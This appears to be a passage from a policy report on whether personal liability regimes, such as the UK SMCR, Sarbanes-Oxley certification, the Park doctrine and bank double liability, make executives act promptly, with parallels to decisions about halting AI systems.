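effect = (UK banks after − UK banks before) − (other firms after − other firms before)

Suppose justified customer complaints fell by 20% at UK banks after 2016 and by 15% at comparable firms elsewhere. The SMCR's estimated effect would be a fall of five percentage points. That estimate is valid only if complaints would have fallen by the same percentage in both groups without the regime.

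No peer-reviewed study seems to make this comparison for the SMCR, although a little-known one may exist. The academic work is mainly legal analysis, such as Hickman's *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* (2022), and interviews, such as those that Hickman and Brener conducted and also published as a peer-reviewed article.

Such a study looks feasible because the regime reached different firms at different times. Banks came under it in March 2016, insurers came fully under it in December 2018, and most firms that only the FCA regulates followed in December 2019. Researchers could compare banks with FCA-only investment firms during the three years and nine months when only the banks were covered. Insurers would make a poorer comparison because their most senior people were under a similar regime before 2018. The separation of retail from investment banking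 would also complicate the comparison, since it affected large banks but not investment firms.

### The enforcement record

The FCA opened 13 investigations under the regime in its first year, according to Compliance Monitor's *There are 13 enforcement investigations under the SMCR, reveals FCA*. Only two concerned senior managers, and the other 11 concerned people in certified roles or likely to be in them. By September 2020 the FCA had opened 34 investigations, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine, according to a freedom of information request by the consultancy Bovill reported in MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*. The PRA had investigated 26 individuals by late 2020, but its completed cases mostly concerned breaches of pre-SMCR rules.

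In response to another request, the FCA gave more detailed figures for later years, covering investigations into senior managers over suspected breaches of the SMCR. These can be compared with its totals for investigations into all individuals, including people who do not work for regulated firms.

| Year | Senior manager cases opened | Senior manager cases closed | All cases against individuals opened |
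|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | 6 | 109 |
| 2023 | 11 | 10 | 48 |
| 2024 | 1 (to October) | 16 (to October) | 33 |

Of the 32 senior manager cases that the FCA closed in this period, two led to a fine or public censure and 28 ended with no formal action. In the other two, the FCA dropped the suspected SMCR breaches before closing them. It was still investigating 23 senior managers. The main issue was honesty, integrity or reputation in seven of these cases, "senior manager failings" in three and systems and controls in another three. The last two categories are the closest to the case of an executive who leaves a faulty system running.

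Between November 2024 and July 2025 the FCA opened seven more investigations into senior managers, three of them chief executives, according to *A View From The Exchange* by Ashurst, a law firm. Ashurst suspected that they worked at smaller firms. Such investigations remain rare. Linklaters, another law firm, puts the number of open FCA investigations at about 0.02% of the senior management functions held.

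### Jes Staley and the cases since

The two best-known cases concern Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays. In 2018 the FCA and the PRA fined him £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. He was the only individual to face enforcement action under the regime in its first six years, according to *Rumblings over UK review of ‘bad apples’ regime*, an article on Risk.net. In 2023 the FCA decided to ban him and fine him £1.8 million for approving a letter to the regulator that contained misleading statements about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Upper Tribunal upheld the ban in June 2025 and reduced the fine to about £1.1 million.

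In both cases, regulators penalised Staley for what he did himself, not for failing to supervise part of the bank, and the same is true of most senior people they have sanctioned since. According to Mondaq's *When Governance Fails*, the hedge fund manager Crispin Odey removed members of his firm's executive committee before it could hold a disciplinary hearing against him. In 2026 the Upper Tribunal upheld his ban and set his fine at about £1.53 million. The FCA also banned and fined two former executives of Blue Horizon Asset Management for dishonesty, according to its *CEO banned for false and misleading statements*. A few days later it banned Howard Duckett, a senior manager at a debt management firm, after a court found that he had repeatedly lied about running another company.

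Odey's firm had a committee with formal power over him, but he owned most of the firm and could replace the committee's members. A founder who controls a company could likewise remove an executive who has the power to halt an AI system.

Cases about poor management are rarer. In one, the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer over a failed move to a new computer system. In another, the FCA fined Demetrios Hadjigeorgiou, the former chief executive of SVS Securities, £56,400 and banned him from senior management in August 2026, seven years after he left the firm. Among other failings, he had not challenged a decision that cost customers 10% of the value of their bonds when they sold them. The FCA applied the older rules because he left before the SMCR covered firms like his.

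In September 2026 the FCA sanctioned two former executives of Vector Wealth, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Regulatory Fronting, Change In Control And The SMCR* (2026). The chief executive had dishonestly acted as a front for a disqualified director. The other, Kadi Kanizi, received a ban and a £20,000 fine for failing to ensure that investors were properly warned about the risks of the bonds he promoted. The law firm concluded that senior managers remain accountable for their responsibilities even if they do not fully understand their own Statement of Responsibilities.

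None of these cases appears to rest on the duty of responsibility, the rule that would apply most directly to an executive who failed to stop something. The FCA's August cases relied on other grounds, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer does not mention the duty among its lessons from Vector Wealth. According to Mondaq, regulators had still not used the duty by May 2026, ten years after the regime began.

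### Deterrence or weak enforcement?

The number of penalties in a year depends on how many senior managers break the rules, how often the regulator finds out, and how often it then pursues a case successfully. Only the number of penalties is public. Two penalties could result from four breaches, each with a 50% chance of punishment, in which case the regime would be working well. They could also result from 200 breaches, each with a 1% chance, and most offenders would then go unpunished.

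Those who favour the first reading argue that the regime is meant to prevent problems. The PRA describes its approach as led by supervision, not enforcement, and some of Hickman and Brener's interviewees thought the number of cases was a poor measure of success. Counting penalties may also understate the threat, because an investigation can leave people under suspicion for years even if no penalty follows. According to Ashurst, the investigations that the FCA closed between November 2024 and July 2025 had lasted 62 months on average.

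Several respondents to the 2023 call for evidence took the opposite view. They feared that senior managers would come to believe breaches had no consequences, and a few wanted more enforcement. The yearly figures give this view some support. The FCA opened one case against a senior manager in ten months of 2024 and seven in the following nine months, and misconduct is unlikely to have changed that much. During those years the FCA was deliberately reducing its caseload, and it opened fewer cases against individuals of all kinds. The number of cases therefore depends at least partly on the FCA's priorities, so a low number is weak evidence that the regime deters misconduct.

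Three kinds of data would help to separate the two readings:

- **Failures at firms.** If serious failures in senior managers' areas had become rarer, relative to firms outside the regime, few penalties would be a sign of deterrence. If failures were as common as before, few penalties would suggest weak enforcement.
- **Random checks.** Regulators could examine a random sample of senior managers' decisions, including those that nobody had complained about. This would give an estimate of how many breaches they normally miss.
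- **Reasons for closing cases.** The FCA could say how many of the 28 senior managers had taken reasonable steps, and how many cases it dropped for lack of evidence or staff.

One existing source of data may shrink, because HM Treasury plans to repeal firms' statutory duty to report breaches of the conduct rules.

To find out whether the regime reduces deferral, researchers would also need to know when senior managers first heard of a fault and when they acted on it. Researchers could then compare the delays before and after a firm joined the regime. A bank's incident logs would normally contain both times, but the surveys and interviews so far have relied on what people remembered and were willing to say.

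## What did executive certification under Sarbanes-Oxley change?

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. The Act requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their company's financial reports. This clearly changed procedures, since most large companies now have a dozen or more employees sign before the two executives do. There is weaker evidence that certification made companies report more honestly, and prosecutors have seldom won a conviction for a false certification.

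For about two months in 2002, only the largest US companies had to provide sworn statements, so researchers could study certification by comparing these companies with smaller ones. Nobody seems to have studied the SMCR this way.

### What the executives sign

Section 302 requires both executives to sign a certificate in every annual and quarterly report. According to GovInfo's *Corporate responsibility for financial reports*, the official text of the law, they state that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts, and give their conclusions on how well the controls work. They must tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about any serious weaknesses in the controls, or fraud by managers,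 that they know of.

The words "based on the officer's knowledge" protect an executive whom others have deceived. But the executive also certifies that the controls are designed to bring important information to his or her attention. An executive who missed a large fraud may therefore have to explain why these controls did not reveal it.

Section 906 requires a second, shorter statement that the report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. Signing it falsely can be a crime, and FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* sets out two levels of penalty. Section 304 deals with pay.

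| Section | What triggers it | State of mind | Maximum consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | A false certificate in a periodic report | The certificate covers what the officer knows | No penalty in the section itself, but the regulator can bring a civil case |
| 906, lesser offence | A false statement accompanying a report | The officer knew the report fell short | $1 million fine and 10 years in prison |
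| 906, greater offence | The same | The officer knew this and certified "willfully" | $5 million fine and 20 years in prison |
| 304 | The company has to correct its accounts because of misconduct | None on the officer's part | Repayment of a year's bonuses, share-based pay and profits from selling the company's shares |

The Act does not define "willfully", which in US criminal law usually means that a person knew the conduct was unlawful. Both offences require actual knowledge that the report was defective, so carelessness is not enough for either. Courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only if the person believed a fact was probably true and took active steps to avoid confirming it.

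Section 304 is the closest the Act comes to liability without fault. Only the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, can enforce it. In 2009 the SEC used it against Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, although it did not accuse him of taking part in the company's fraud. He agreed in 2011 to repay $2.8 million. Executives have a reason to look for problems early if they can lose money over misconduct at the company while they were in charge. But the rule applies only if the company has to restate its accounts, which gives executives a reason to resist a restatement.

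### Chains of signatures

The chief executive of a large company cannot check every figure in its accounts, so companies ask the people who supply the figures to sign as well, a practice called sub-certification. For example, the head of a division might certify that its sales figures are complete, and the finance chief would rely on that certification.

Sub-certification spread quickly, although the Act does not require it. IAS Plus' *Companies requiring "subcertifications" of financial information* (2003) reported that more than two thirds of 555 corporate treasury and finance officials surveyed already had to certify the information they provided. Society for Corporate Governance's *Benchmarking SOX 302 Sub-Certifications* (2018) found that companies most often collected 11 to 20 signatures for each report, and that 19% collected 50 or more. *Sub-Certifications Are a Common Practice with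 Significant Variation* (2026) reported that, of 102 public companies surveyed, 92% used sub-certifications every quarter and 57% had automated the process.

These signatures can move information up the company. A manager who doubts a figure has to either raise the problem or sign something false, and it is harder to stay silent when a form includes a direct question. GAO's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* explains that the SEC's rule under section 302 also requires companies to maintain and regularly evaluate procedures for collecting the information they have to disclose.

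But sub-certifications can also shift blame to the subordinates who sign them. A chief executive with 50 signed forms can argue that they were good reason to trust the accounts, and that whoever signed the inaccurate one is at fault. Stephen Poss, a lawyer quoted by Compliance Week, said some executives thought they could sign their own certificates on the strength of these forms alone, but warned that "subcertifications are not a substitute for diligence and knowledge." In the same article, a risk consultant said most companies' sub-certification was ineffective.

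Sub-certification is meant to prevent diffusion of responsibility, but it may even discourage people from reporting fraud. Lowe, Pope and Samuels argue in *An Examination of Financial Sub-Certification and Timing of Fraud* that if a manager commits fraud and then certifies that there is none, subordinates who know about it will feel less personally responsible for reporting it. Sub-certification may also affect how hard people work to get a figure right. In an experiment described in *Subcertification and Relationship Quality* (Vance, 2010), subordinates who got on well with their manager put more effort into an accounting estimate, and the effect of making them sign for it depended on that relationship. Sub-certification could therefore help in some departments and do little in others.

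Companies have good data on how many people sign, but the surveys do not measure how often asking for a signature uncovers a problem. A count of the forms that employees refused to sign, or signed with a reservation, would be more useful.

### The 2002 order and the stock market

On 27 June 2002, before Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 companies with annual revenues above $1.2 billion to swear that their recent reports were accurate, or to explain under oath why they could not. Most had until 14 August. Harvey Pitt, the SEC's chairman, said the aim was to make executives take personal responsibility and think seriously about what they disclosed, according to Mondo Visione's *SEC Staff Completes Processing of CEO, CFO Statements*.

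If investors had doubted the accounts, a sworn statement should have raised the share price. Economists test this with an event study, which estimates how a company's shares normally move with the market and then looks for an unusual movement on the day of the event:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

α and β are estimates from the months before the event. If a bank's shares normally rise as much as the market (α = 0, β = 1) but rise 3% on a day when the market rises 2%, the abnormal return is 1%.

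In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem examined the 688 companies they counted as facing the August deadline. They found no significant price reaction, whether or not a company's executives certified, and called the order a "non-event". Haslem's explanation, reported in Yeager (2007), in *FSU researcher*, was that investors had already worked out which companies were good or bad. This is plausible for the companies that did not certify, since all were bankrupt or had well-known accounting problems.

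Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, thought banks might be different because outsiders find their loans and trading positions hard to value. She studied 40 of the 44 banking groups covered by the order. On their certification days, their shares rose an average of 0.2% to 0.3% more than expected, a statistically insignificant gain. But the first two banks to certify, on 31 July, gained more than 2%, and banks that had yet to certify also rose that day. Hirtle concluded that investors had inferred the others would follow. Adding the 31 July gain to the gain on each bank's own certification day gave a statistically significant total of 0.85% to 1%.

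President Bush had signed Sarbanes-Oxley the day before those first two certifications, so investors might have been reacting to the Act. To rule out events that affected all banks, Hirtle looked at the 25 next-largest banks, which the order did not cover, and found no significant gain. Since the Act applied to those banks too, this supports her reading. The result still comes from only a few days of trading in 40 companies, and much of it from one day.

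Other studies of the same order conflict with the "non-event" finding. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reports positive abnormal returns for certifying companies on average. In a letter to the SEC, Griffin (2003) described research with David Lont that found larger price swings than usual around the order, the passage of the Act and the first certifications. Griffin and Lont criticised Bhattacharya and his co-authors for not allowing for earnings announcements made around the same time, and for including the days around certification in their measure of normal price swings, which would make an effect harder to detect. But larger swings show only that investors reacted, and Griffin thought they reflected confusion about what certification would cost.

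The studies suggest that the oath reassured investors in some companies, with the most convincing evidence coming from banks. They offer much less evidence on whether executives did anything differently. Investors also did not identify every company with false accounts. Executives at the hospital operator HealthSouth, for example, swore to false accounts on 14 August 2002, and the fraud did not become public until the following March.

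### From accounting tricks to real decisions

A better test of conduct is whether companies manipulated their profits less. *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2004), the best-known study, covers 8,157 non-financial companies from 1987 to 2005, with 87,217 annual observations.

The study distinguishes two ways a company can reach a profit target. It can change its accounting, for example by underestimating how many customers will fail to pay, or change its operations, for example by cutting research or offering discounts in December to bring sales forward. Changing operations usually costs shareholders more, but auditors are less likely to object because the transactions are real.

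To detect accounting manipulation, Cohen and colleagues started from accruals, the gap between a company's reported earnings and the cash its operations brought in:

accruals = earnings − operating cash flow

discretionary accruals = actual accruals − accruals predicted for a company of that kind

The prediction is based on the company's sales growth, its property and equipment, and the pattern in its industry that year. Unusually large discretionary accruals suggest manipulation, although they can have innocent causes such as a merger. To detect changes in the business, the study looked for abnormal levels of cash flow, production costs, and spending such as advertising and research.

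Discretionary accruals grew from 1987 until the Act and then fell significantly, with most of the fall in accruals that raised profits. Meanwhile, signs that managers were manipulating profits through business decisions increased, so managers seem to have moved from a method that had become riskier to one that was harder to detect. The same shift occurred at companies that had only just avoided a loss, matched the previous year's profit or met analysts' forecasts.

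Two details in the paper weaken the second half of this finding. Real manipulation was already higher in 2000 and 2001, before the Act, after controlling for factors such as executive pay. And companies that only just met their targets showed less real manipulation than other companies, both before and after the Act, which is odd if they were the most likely to manipulate.

Later work raises more doubts. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, supported many of the original conclusions but had "mixed success" in replicating the study, and found that the trends depended partly on research design choices. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* found that both kinds of manipulation fell soon after the reforms, but that accounting manipulation later returned to its old level while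 manipulation of the business stayed lower. On that evidence, managers did not switch from one method to the other.

The possibility of a switch still matters for AI. A signature covers only the statements on the form, so an executive who has to sign that a model passed its safety tests could respond by choosing easier tests instead of fixing the model.

### Separating the signature from the rest of the Act

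Even if accounts improved after 2002, certification may not be the reason. Sarbanes-Oxley also created a regulator for auditors, restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients, gave audit committees more power and required companies to report on their internal controls. At the same time, the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, investors became more suspicious, and newspapers carried pictures of executives in handcuffs. Cohen and colleagues decline to attribute the fall in manipulation to the Act alone.

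The June order could have provided a cleaner comparison, because companies with revenues just below $1.2 billion did not have to certify. But the SEC extended certification to all listed companies on 29 August, so researchers had time to study share prices, but not to find out whether executives had changed how they ran their companies.

*Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies whose executives certified voluntarily, before they had to, were less likely to inflate their profits. The natural explanation is that honest executives were more willing to sign. If so, signing indicated honesty but didn't cause it, and making it compulsory would remove much of its value as a signal.

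### Richard Scrushy and the problem of knowledge

The HealthSouth case was the first major test of the criminal penalties. Prosecutors said the company had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion, and they charged its founder and chief executive, Richard Scrushy, with offences that included false certification. He was the first chief executive to stand trial under Sarbanes-Oxley. Fifteen former HealthSouth executives had pleaded guilty, and all five of the company's former finance chiefs testified that Scrushy knew about the fraud.

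His lawyers argued that these subordinates had carried out the fraud and hidden it from him. They also pointed out that the witnesses were admitted liars who hoped for shorter sentences. In June 2005 the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts.

No one disputed that the accounts were false or that Scrushy had signed for them. His certificate proved that he was responsible for the accounts, but to convict him under section 906, the jury had to be sure he knew they were false. His subordinates' signatures did not help show what he knew, since people hiding a fraud will also sign false certifications.

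The standard of proof also mattered. In 2009 an Alabama judge in a shareholders' civil case found that Scrushy had known about the fraud and taken part in it, and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. The civil standard of proof, which UK regulators also use, is lower than the criminal one. This is one reason a duty enforced by a regulator may be more useful than a crime with a long maximum sentence.

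Juries do not always believe chief executives who plead ignorance. Three months before Scrushy was acquitted despite his certification, another jury convicted Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom, who also said he had not known about his company's fraud. The conduct came before Sarbanes-Oxley, so prosecutors relied on older fraud laws and had no certification to use against him.

Having to certify HealthSouth's accounts frightened Weston Smith, its finance chief in August 2002, but the fraud continued for another seven months. Smith reportedly refused at first to sign the sworn statement, then gave in under pressure. He later went to the authorities and pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification.

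Prosecutors have rarely used section 906 since. They can usually charge the same conduct as securities fraud or wire fraud, which also carry long sentences. Certificates have also been of limited use to shareholders who sue for fraud. In *Garfield v. NDC Health* (2006), a federal appeals court held that a false certificate is evidence of fraudulent intent only if the signer had reason to suspect the accounts, for instance because of glaring irregularities. Executives nonetheless universally revile the certificates, according to *SOX302 Certifications* (Zito, 2020).

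### Punishing a person who had the authority to act

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine in US food and medicines law, by contrast, a court can convict executives of a misdemeanour (a minor crime) if they had the authority to prevent a violation, even without proof that they knew of it or intended it.

The leading case is *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse, and the Food and Drug Administration wrote to Park about it. He consulted the company's head of legal affairs, who told him the manager in Baltimore was dealing with the problem. A second inspection two months later found improved conditions but still some signs of rodents near the food.

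Park testified that he did not think he could have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him, and he was fined $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. It held that the government had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he had failed to do so. Executives can escape conviction by showing that they were powerless to prevent the violation. The dissenters thought the jury should at least have had to find that Park was careless.

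The penalty was heavier in a later case. In 2010 eggs from Quality Egg, an Iowa company run by Jack DeCoster and his son Peter, caused a national outbreak of salmonella, and the company recalled more than 500 million eggs. Both men pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers, and in 2015 a judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. They appealed against the prison terms, arguing that they had not known the eggs were contaminated, and the government accepted this. An appeals court upheld the sentences by two votes to one in 2016, partly because it thought the DeCosters should have known of the risk. Tests had repeatedly found salmonella in the company's barns and hens, but the company had not diverted eggs from the market before July 2010.

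The DeCosters' failure closely resembles putting off a decision to halt an AI system. They had warning signs but no proof that the product was dangerous, and they kept selling it. Their lack of knowledge would have been a defence under section 906, but under the *Park* doctrine it was at most a reason for a lighter sentence.

The doctrine therefore removes the advantage executives gain from not knowing, which troubled the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards. It is also harsher than the UK's duty of responsibility, because prosecutors do not have to show that the executive's steps were unreasonable. Critics object that this can punish people for what others did, especially now that prison is a real possibility. It could also encourage executives to avoid formal authority, so a law on this model would have to say who must hold it. These cases establish what courts will punish,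 but they are not evidence that the threat makes executives act sooner.

### Signing on a date and stopping in time

Executives certify a state of affairs on a date known months ahead, so staff have time to gather evidence and signatures. Yet most of the banks in Hirtle's study certified in the last three days before the 2002 deadline. Many had an innocent reason for the timing, because they were filing their quarterly reports on the same day, but the deadline still prompted them to sign.

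An AI system can become dangerous between certification dates. Suppose an executive certifies on 31 March that a system's safeguards work, and on 3 April engineers find a way around them. The certificate was true when the executive signed it, and the next one is not due until the end of June. It does not require anyone to switch the system off in April. Collecting 20 signatures before switching it off would add to the delay.

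Signatures could do more before a model is released than after. If a company cannot release a model until a named executive has signed for its safety, an executive who waits for more evidence keeps it off the market, whereas waiting after release leaves it running. A law could make a running system stop by default, by having permission to run it expire unless the executive renews it, perhaps every week. But the more often executives had to renew it, the more likely renewal would be to become routine, as some UK firms say annual certification has. Annual or one-off statements, such as the yearly certificate that US brokers' chief executives sign and the compliance statements in some AI bills, are even less closely tied to the decision to halt a system, which may have to be made within hours.

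The *Park* doctrine fits a halt decision better, because it covers failing to correct a violation promptly and applies to whoever had the authority to correct it. But, like the UK's duty of responsibility, it applies only where a rule already exists. Park and the DeCosters had broken a ban on selling contaminated food, and the doctrine would need a similar rule for AI.

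## Does personal liability make decision-makers more cautious?

Historical evidence from banking suggests that personal liability makes decision-makers more cautious, at least when they could lose a large part of their own wealth. In 19th-century New England, bankers took more risks when the law protected more of their household's money. However, psychologists have found that people responsible for a decision that goes wrong often commit more money to it. An executive who approved an AI system could similarly find it hard to halt the system.

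The effect of liability is hard to measure because cautious and reckless people may choose different posts. Researchers therefore look for cases in which people's exposure to liability differed for reasons largely unrelated to their character.

### New England bankers and their wives' property

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) examines New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when a banker's personal liability could depend on whether he had married before or after his state changed its law on marital property.

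Under the common law that American states inherited from England, a woman's money and other movable property generally became her husband's when they married, so his creditors could take it. The new laws let a wife keep her property separate, which protected it from his creditors. Only bankers who married after the laws passed gained this protection.

Bankers had good reason to worry about creditors, because most US bank shares carried double liability and bank managers usually owned a lot of shares. If a bank failed, its shareholders lost their investment and could also have to pay up to the face value of their shares towards its debts. Suppose two bankers each had $20,000 of their own and a wife who brought another $20,000 to the marriage. If their banks failed with large enough debts, the one who married before the law could lose $40,000 and the one who married after it could lose $20,000.

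The study's design has three steps:

1. Sort bank managers by whether they married before or after the law changed.
2. Compare how their banks lent, borrowed and reported losses, and how they fared in the Long Depression of 1873 to 1878.
3. Check whether the differences were larger for managers whose liability had fallen the most.

Banks whose managers married after a law that reduced their personal liability borrowed more relative to their capital and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also took longer to recognise losses, and they lost more capital and deposits in the depression. All these effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability had fallen the most.

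Wedding dates are not random. Bankers who married later were probably younger, and might have taken more risks whatever the law said. But age alone would not explain why the effects were strongest where the law removed the most liability, so the third step makes the result much more convincing.

The finding that bankers more exposed to personal liability recognised losses sooner is the most relevant to the decision to halt an AI system. A banker who recognises a loss has to admit that a loan has failed, just as an executive who halts an AI system has to admit that it may be unsafe.

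### Double liability in the Great Depression

Marriage laws changed individual managers' exposure, while double liability applied to all of a bank's shareholders. A few states let the banks they regulated operate with single liability, under which shareholders could lose only what they had invested, so researchers could compare banks under the two rules.

The earlier results are mixed. Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, concluded that double liability reduced risk-taking before the Great Depression but did not guarantee stability during widespread financial trouble. In his data, single-liability states had more bank failures in normal times but fewer in crises, especially in 1930. Tyler Goodspeed's 2019 study found nearly the reverse in an earlier crisis, the Panic of 1837, when single-liability banks were more likely to fail. Kris Mitchener found no significant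 relation in county data for 1929 to 1933.

Differences between states could explain some of this disagreement, since a farming state and an industrial one would have suffered different shocks. Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, tried to remove these differences by comparing about 4,200 state-regulated banks in neighbouring states. They matched banks in single-liability states such as New Jersey and Tennessee with banks of similar size in double-liability neighbours such as New York and Kentucky. The matched banks were in the same Federal Reserve district, because the regional Reserve banks responded to the crisis differently.

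A bank counted as distressed if it suspended business, was bought by another bank or had to raise new capital to replace its losses. The distress rate was 29% higher among single-liability banks. This is a relative difference, so if 20% of double-liability banks had become distressed, about 26% of single-liability banks would have. Single-liability banks were 20% more likely to close permanently and 69% more likely to be taken over.

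Aldunate and colleagues also checked their result using nationally regulated banks, which had double liability in every state, as a control group. If New Jersey had a worse depression than New York, its national banks should have suffered too. The result held in this difference-in-differences comparison.

It is still hard to tell what the single-liability banks did differently, because in 1928 they had no more debt and no less cash than the others. They may have made loans whose extra risk did not show on their balance sheets. Or, after their first losses, they may have started "gambling for resurrection", making risky bets to recover the money because shareholders had little left to lose. An AI company close to bankruptcy could have a similar reason to keep a doubtful product running.

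### When one person's liability relaxes everyone else

Haelim Anderson, Daniel Barth and Dong Beom Choi read the evidence differently in Liberty Street Economics' *“Skin in the Game,” Depositor Discipline, and Bank Risk Taking* (2018). Double liability gave shareholders more to lose but depositors less, because depositors could expect shareholders to cover part of their losses. Depositors therefore had less reason to watch the bank and withdraw their money at the first bad news, which could cancel out the effect of shareholders having more to lose.

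One study compared two groups of New Jersey banks that faced similar rules on capital and reserves, one with double liability and the other with single liability. Between 1926 and 1929, both groups held similar amounts of cash and capital relative to their assets, which suggests that double liability did not curb risk during the boom. Between 1930 and 1932, the double-liability banks lost about 1.5% of their deposits every six months, compared with 3.7% at the single-liability banks. In New York, where the two corresponding groups both had double liability, deposit losses did not differ significantly.

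Aldunate and colleagues observed similar withdrawals but attributed them to the single-liability banks' worse condition. They also noted that researchers can measure withdrawals only at surviving banks. Their explanation fits the higher failure rate better, although both effects could have operated at once.

The argument about depositors may also apply to AI. If a law made one executive at a developer answerable for halting a system, the cloud host and the companies using the system might watch it less closely. The parallel is imperfect, because depositors relaxed when someone else would bear part of their loss, whereas a fine on an executive would not compensate a host or a customer. Hosts and customers might still relax if they assumed that fear of a penalty was making the executive watch the system closely.

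During the Depression, double liability left many bank shareholders with large bills when they were already in financial trouble, although they had taken no part in running their banks. Their resentment and the arrival of deposit insurance led states to abolish the rule soon after 1933. This history is a practical argument for placing liability on people who have control.

In his own summary of the research, also called *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (2021), Aldunate conjectures that double liability worked mainly by exposing directors and managers to personal losses, since they were often large shareholders. If so, the research is better evidence about managers than it first appears. But the researchers inferred this from how banks were owned at the time, and did not separate the effect on managers from the effect on other shareholders.

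### Less liability for directors in Nevada

In 2001 Nevada removed much of the liability that company directors and officers faced for breaching their fiduciary duties, which require them to act carefully and put the company's interests before their own. Under the new default, they are liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowingly breaking the law, according to *Litigation Risk and Debt Contracting* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021). The change applied to every company incorporated in Nevada and required no shareholder vote, so existing companies had not chosen it.

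*Litigation Risk and Agency Costs* (Donelson and Yust, 2014) used difference-in-differences to compare Nevada companies with others before and after the change. Nevada companies lost value, especially those whose investors had weaker protection. Their operating performance also got worse, and they more often had to correct errors in their published accounts. The increase in errors is the most useful result here because it suggests that managers became less careful, whereas a fall in value could have many causes.

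Eldar (2017), in *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value?*, disputes the finding on value. He argues that Donelson and Yust had limited data and misunderstood what the 2001 law changed for Nevada companies. He found no negative effect on the share prices of 106 companies around the time the law passed. He also compared companies by Tobin's Q (roughly, market value divided by assets). Nevada law seemed to benefit the small companies that chose it, perhaps because they saved money on lawsuits, but the average effect across all companies was zero or negative.

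Eldar accepts that Nevada companies correct their accounts more often, but he suggests this may be because fragile companies choose Nevada. That explanation works less well for companies already there when the law changed. Eldar also mainly asks whether shareholders lost money. Shareholders could gain from a law that saves legal costs even if managers become more careless, so his results do not settle whether liability makes people cautious.

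Some US states are reducing the liability of company managers. Texas lets companies opt in to Nevada's protection, and Nevada has extended that protection to controlling shareholders, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Nevada v. Delaware* (2026). An AI law that named a responsible executive would therefore move in the opposite direction from part of US company law.

### Putting more money into a failing decision

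All these studies compare people who had more to lose with people who had less. Laboratory experiments can instead test how people behave after their own decision has gone wrong.

Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) is the classic experiment. He asked 240 business students to play a company's finance officer. Some first chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research and development. They then saw figures showing that the chosen division had done well or badly in the following years, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. The others made only the second decision, after learning that another officer had made the first.

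Students who had chosen a division that did badly gave it an average of about $13 million of the new money, while those who had inherited the same failure gave it about $9 million. When the division had done well, both groups gave it $8 million to $9 million.

Both groups facing a failure had the same figures, so the struggling division's possible need for money can't explain why those responsible for the failure spent $4 million more on it. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, meaning that people wanted to show themselves or others that their first decision had been right. Psychologists call the pattern escalation of commitment.

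The participants were students spending imaginary money, and they faced no financial penalty for a bad decision. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput later looked for the same pattern in 132 Californian banks over nine years, in *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997). They found that banks recognised and wrote off more bad loans after a change of senior managers. The people who had made the loans may have been reluctant to give up on them. But new managers also have a reason to write off loans quickly, since they can blame the losses on their predecessors, so self-justification may explain only part of the result.

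The evidence of escalation can be reconciled with the evidence from New England, where the more exposed bankers recognised losses sooner, because the two studies varied different things. The New England study compared managers who were all responsible for their banks but had different amounts to lose. Staw compared people who had made a decision with people who had inherited it, and none of them had anything to lose. The prospect of losing money could therefore make an executive careful before approving a system, and having approved it could make the same executive slow to admit a mistake.

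### Judging the decision or the result

Itamar Simonson and Staw tested ways of reducing escalation in *Deescalation Strategies* (1992). Participants chose a product to support, learned that it had done badly and then decided how much more to spend on it. The researchers told some participants they would be judged on how they made the decision, and others on how it turned out. Those judged on the process spent less on the failing product than those judged on the outcome.

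Setting a minimum target in advance and agreeing to change course if the product missed it also worked. So did making failure less threatening to the person deciding. The second result is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on heavy penalties, because a penalty makes admitting failure more threatening.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that accountability does not reliably improve judgement. It is most likely to make people think hard and question themselves if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience:

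- whose own views they do not know;
- that cares about accuracy;
- that is interested in how they decided, and not only in the result;
- that is reasonably well informed; and
- that has a legitimate reason to ask.

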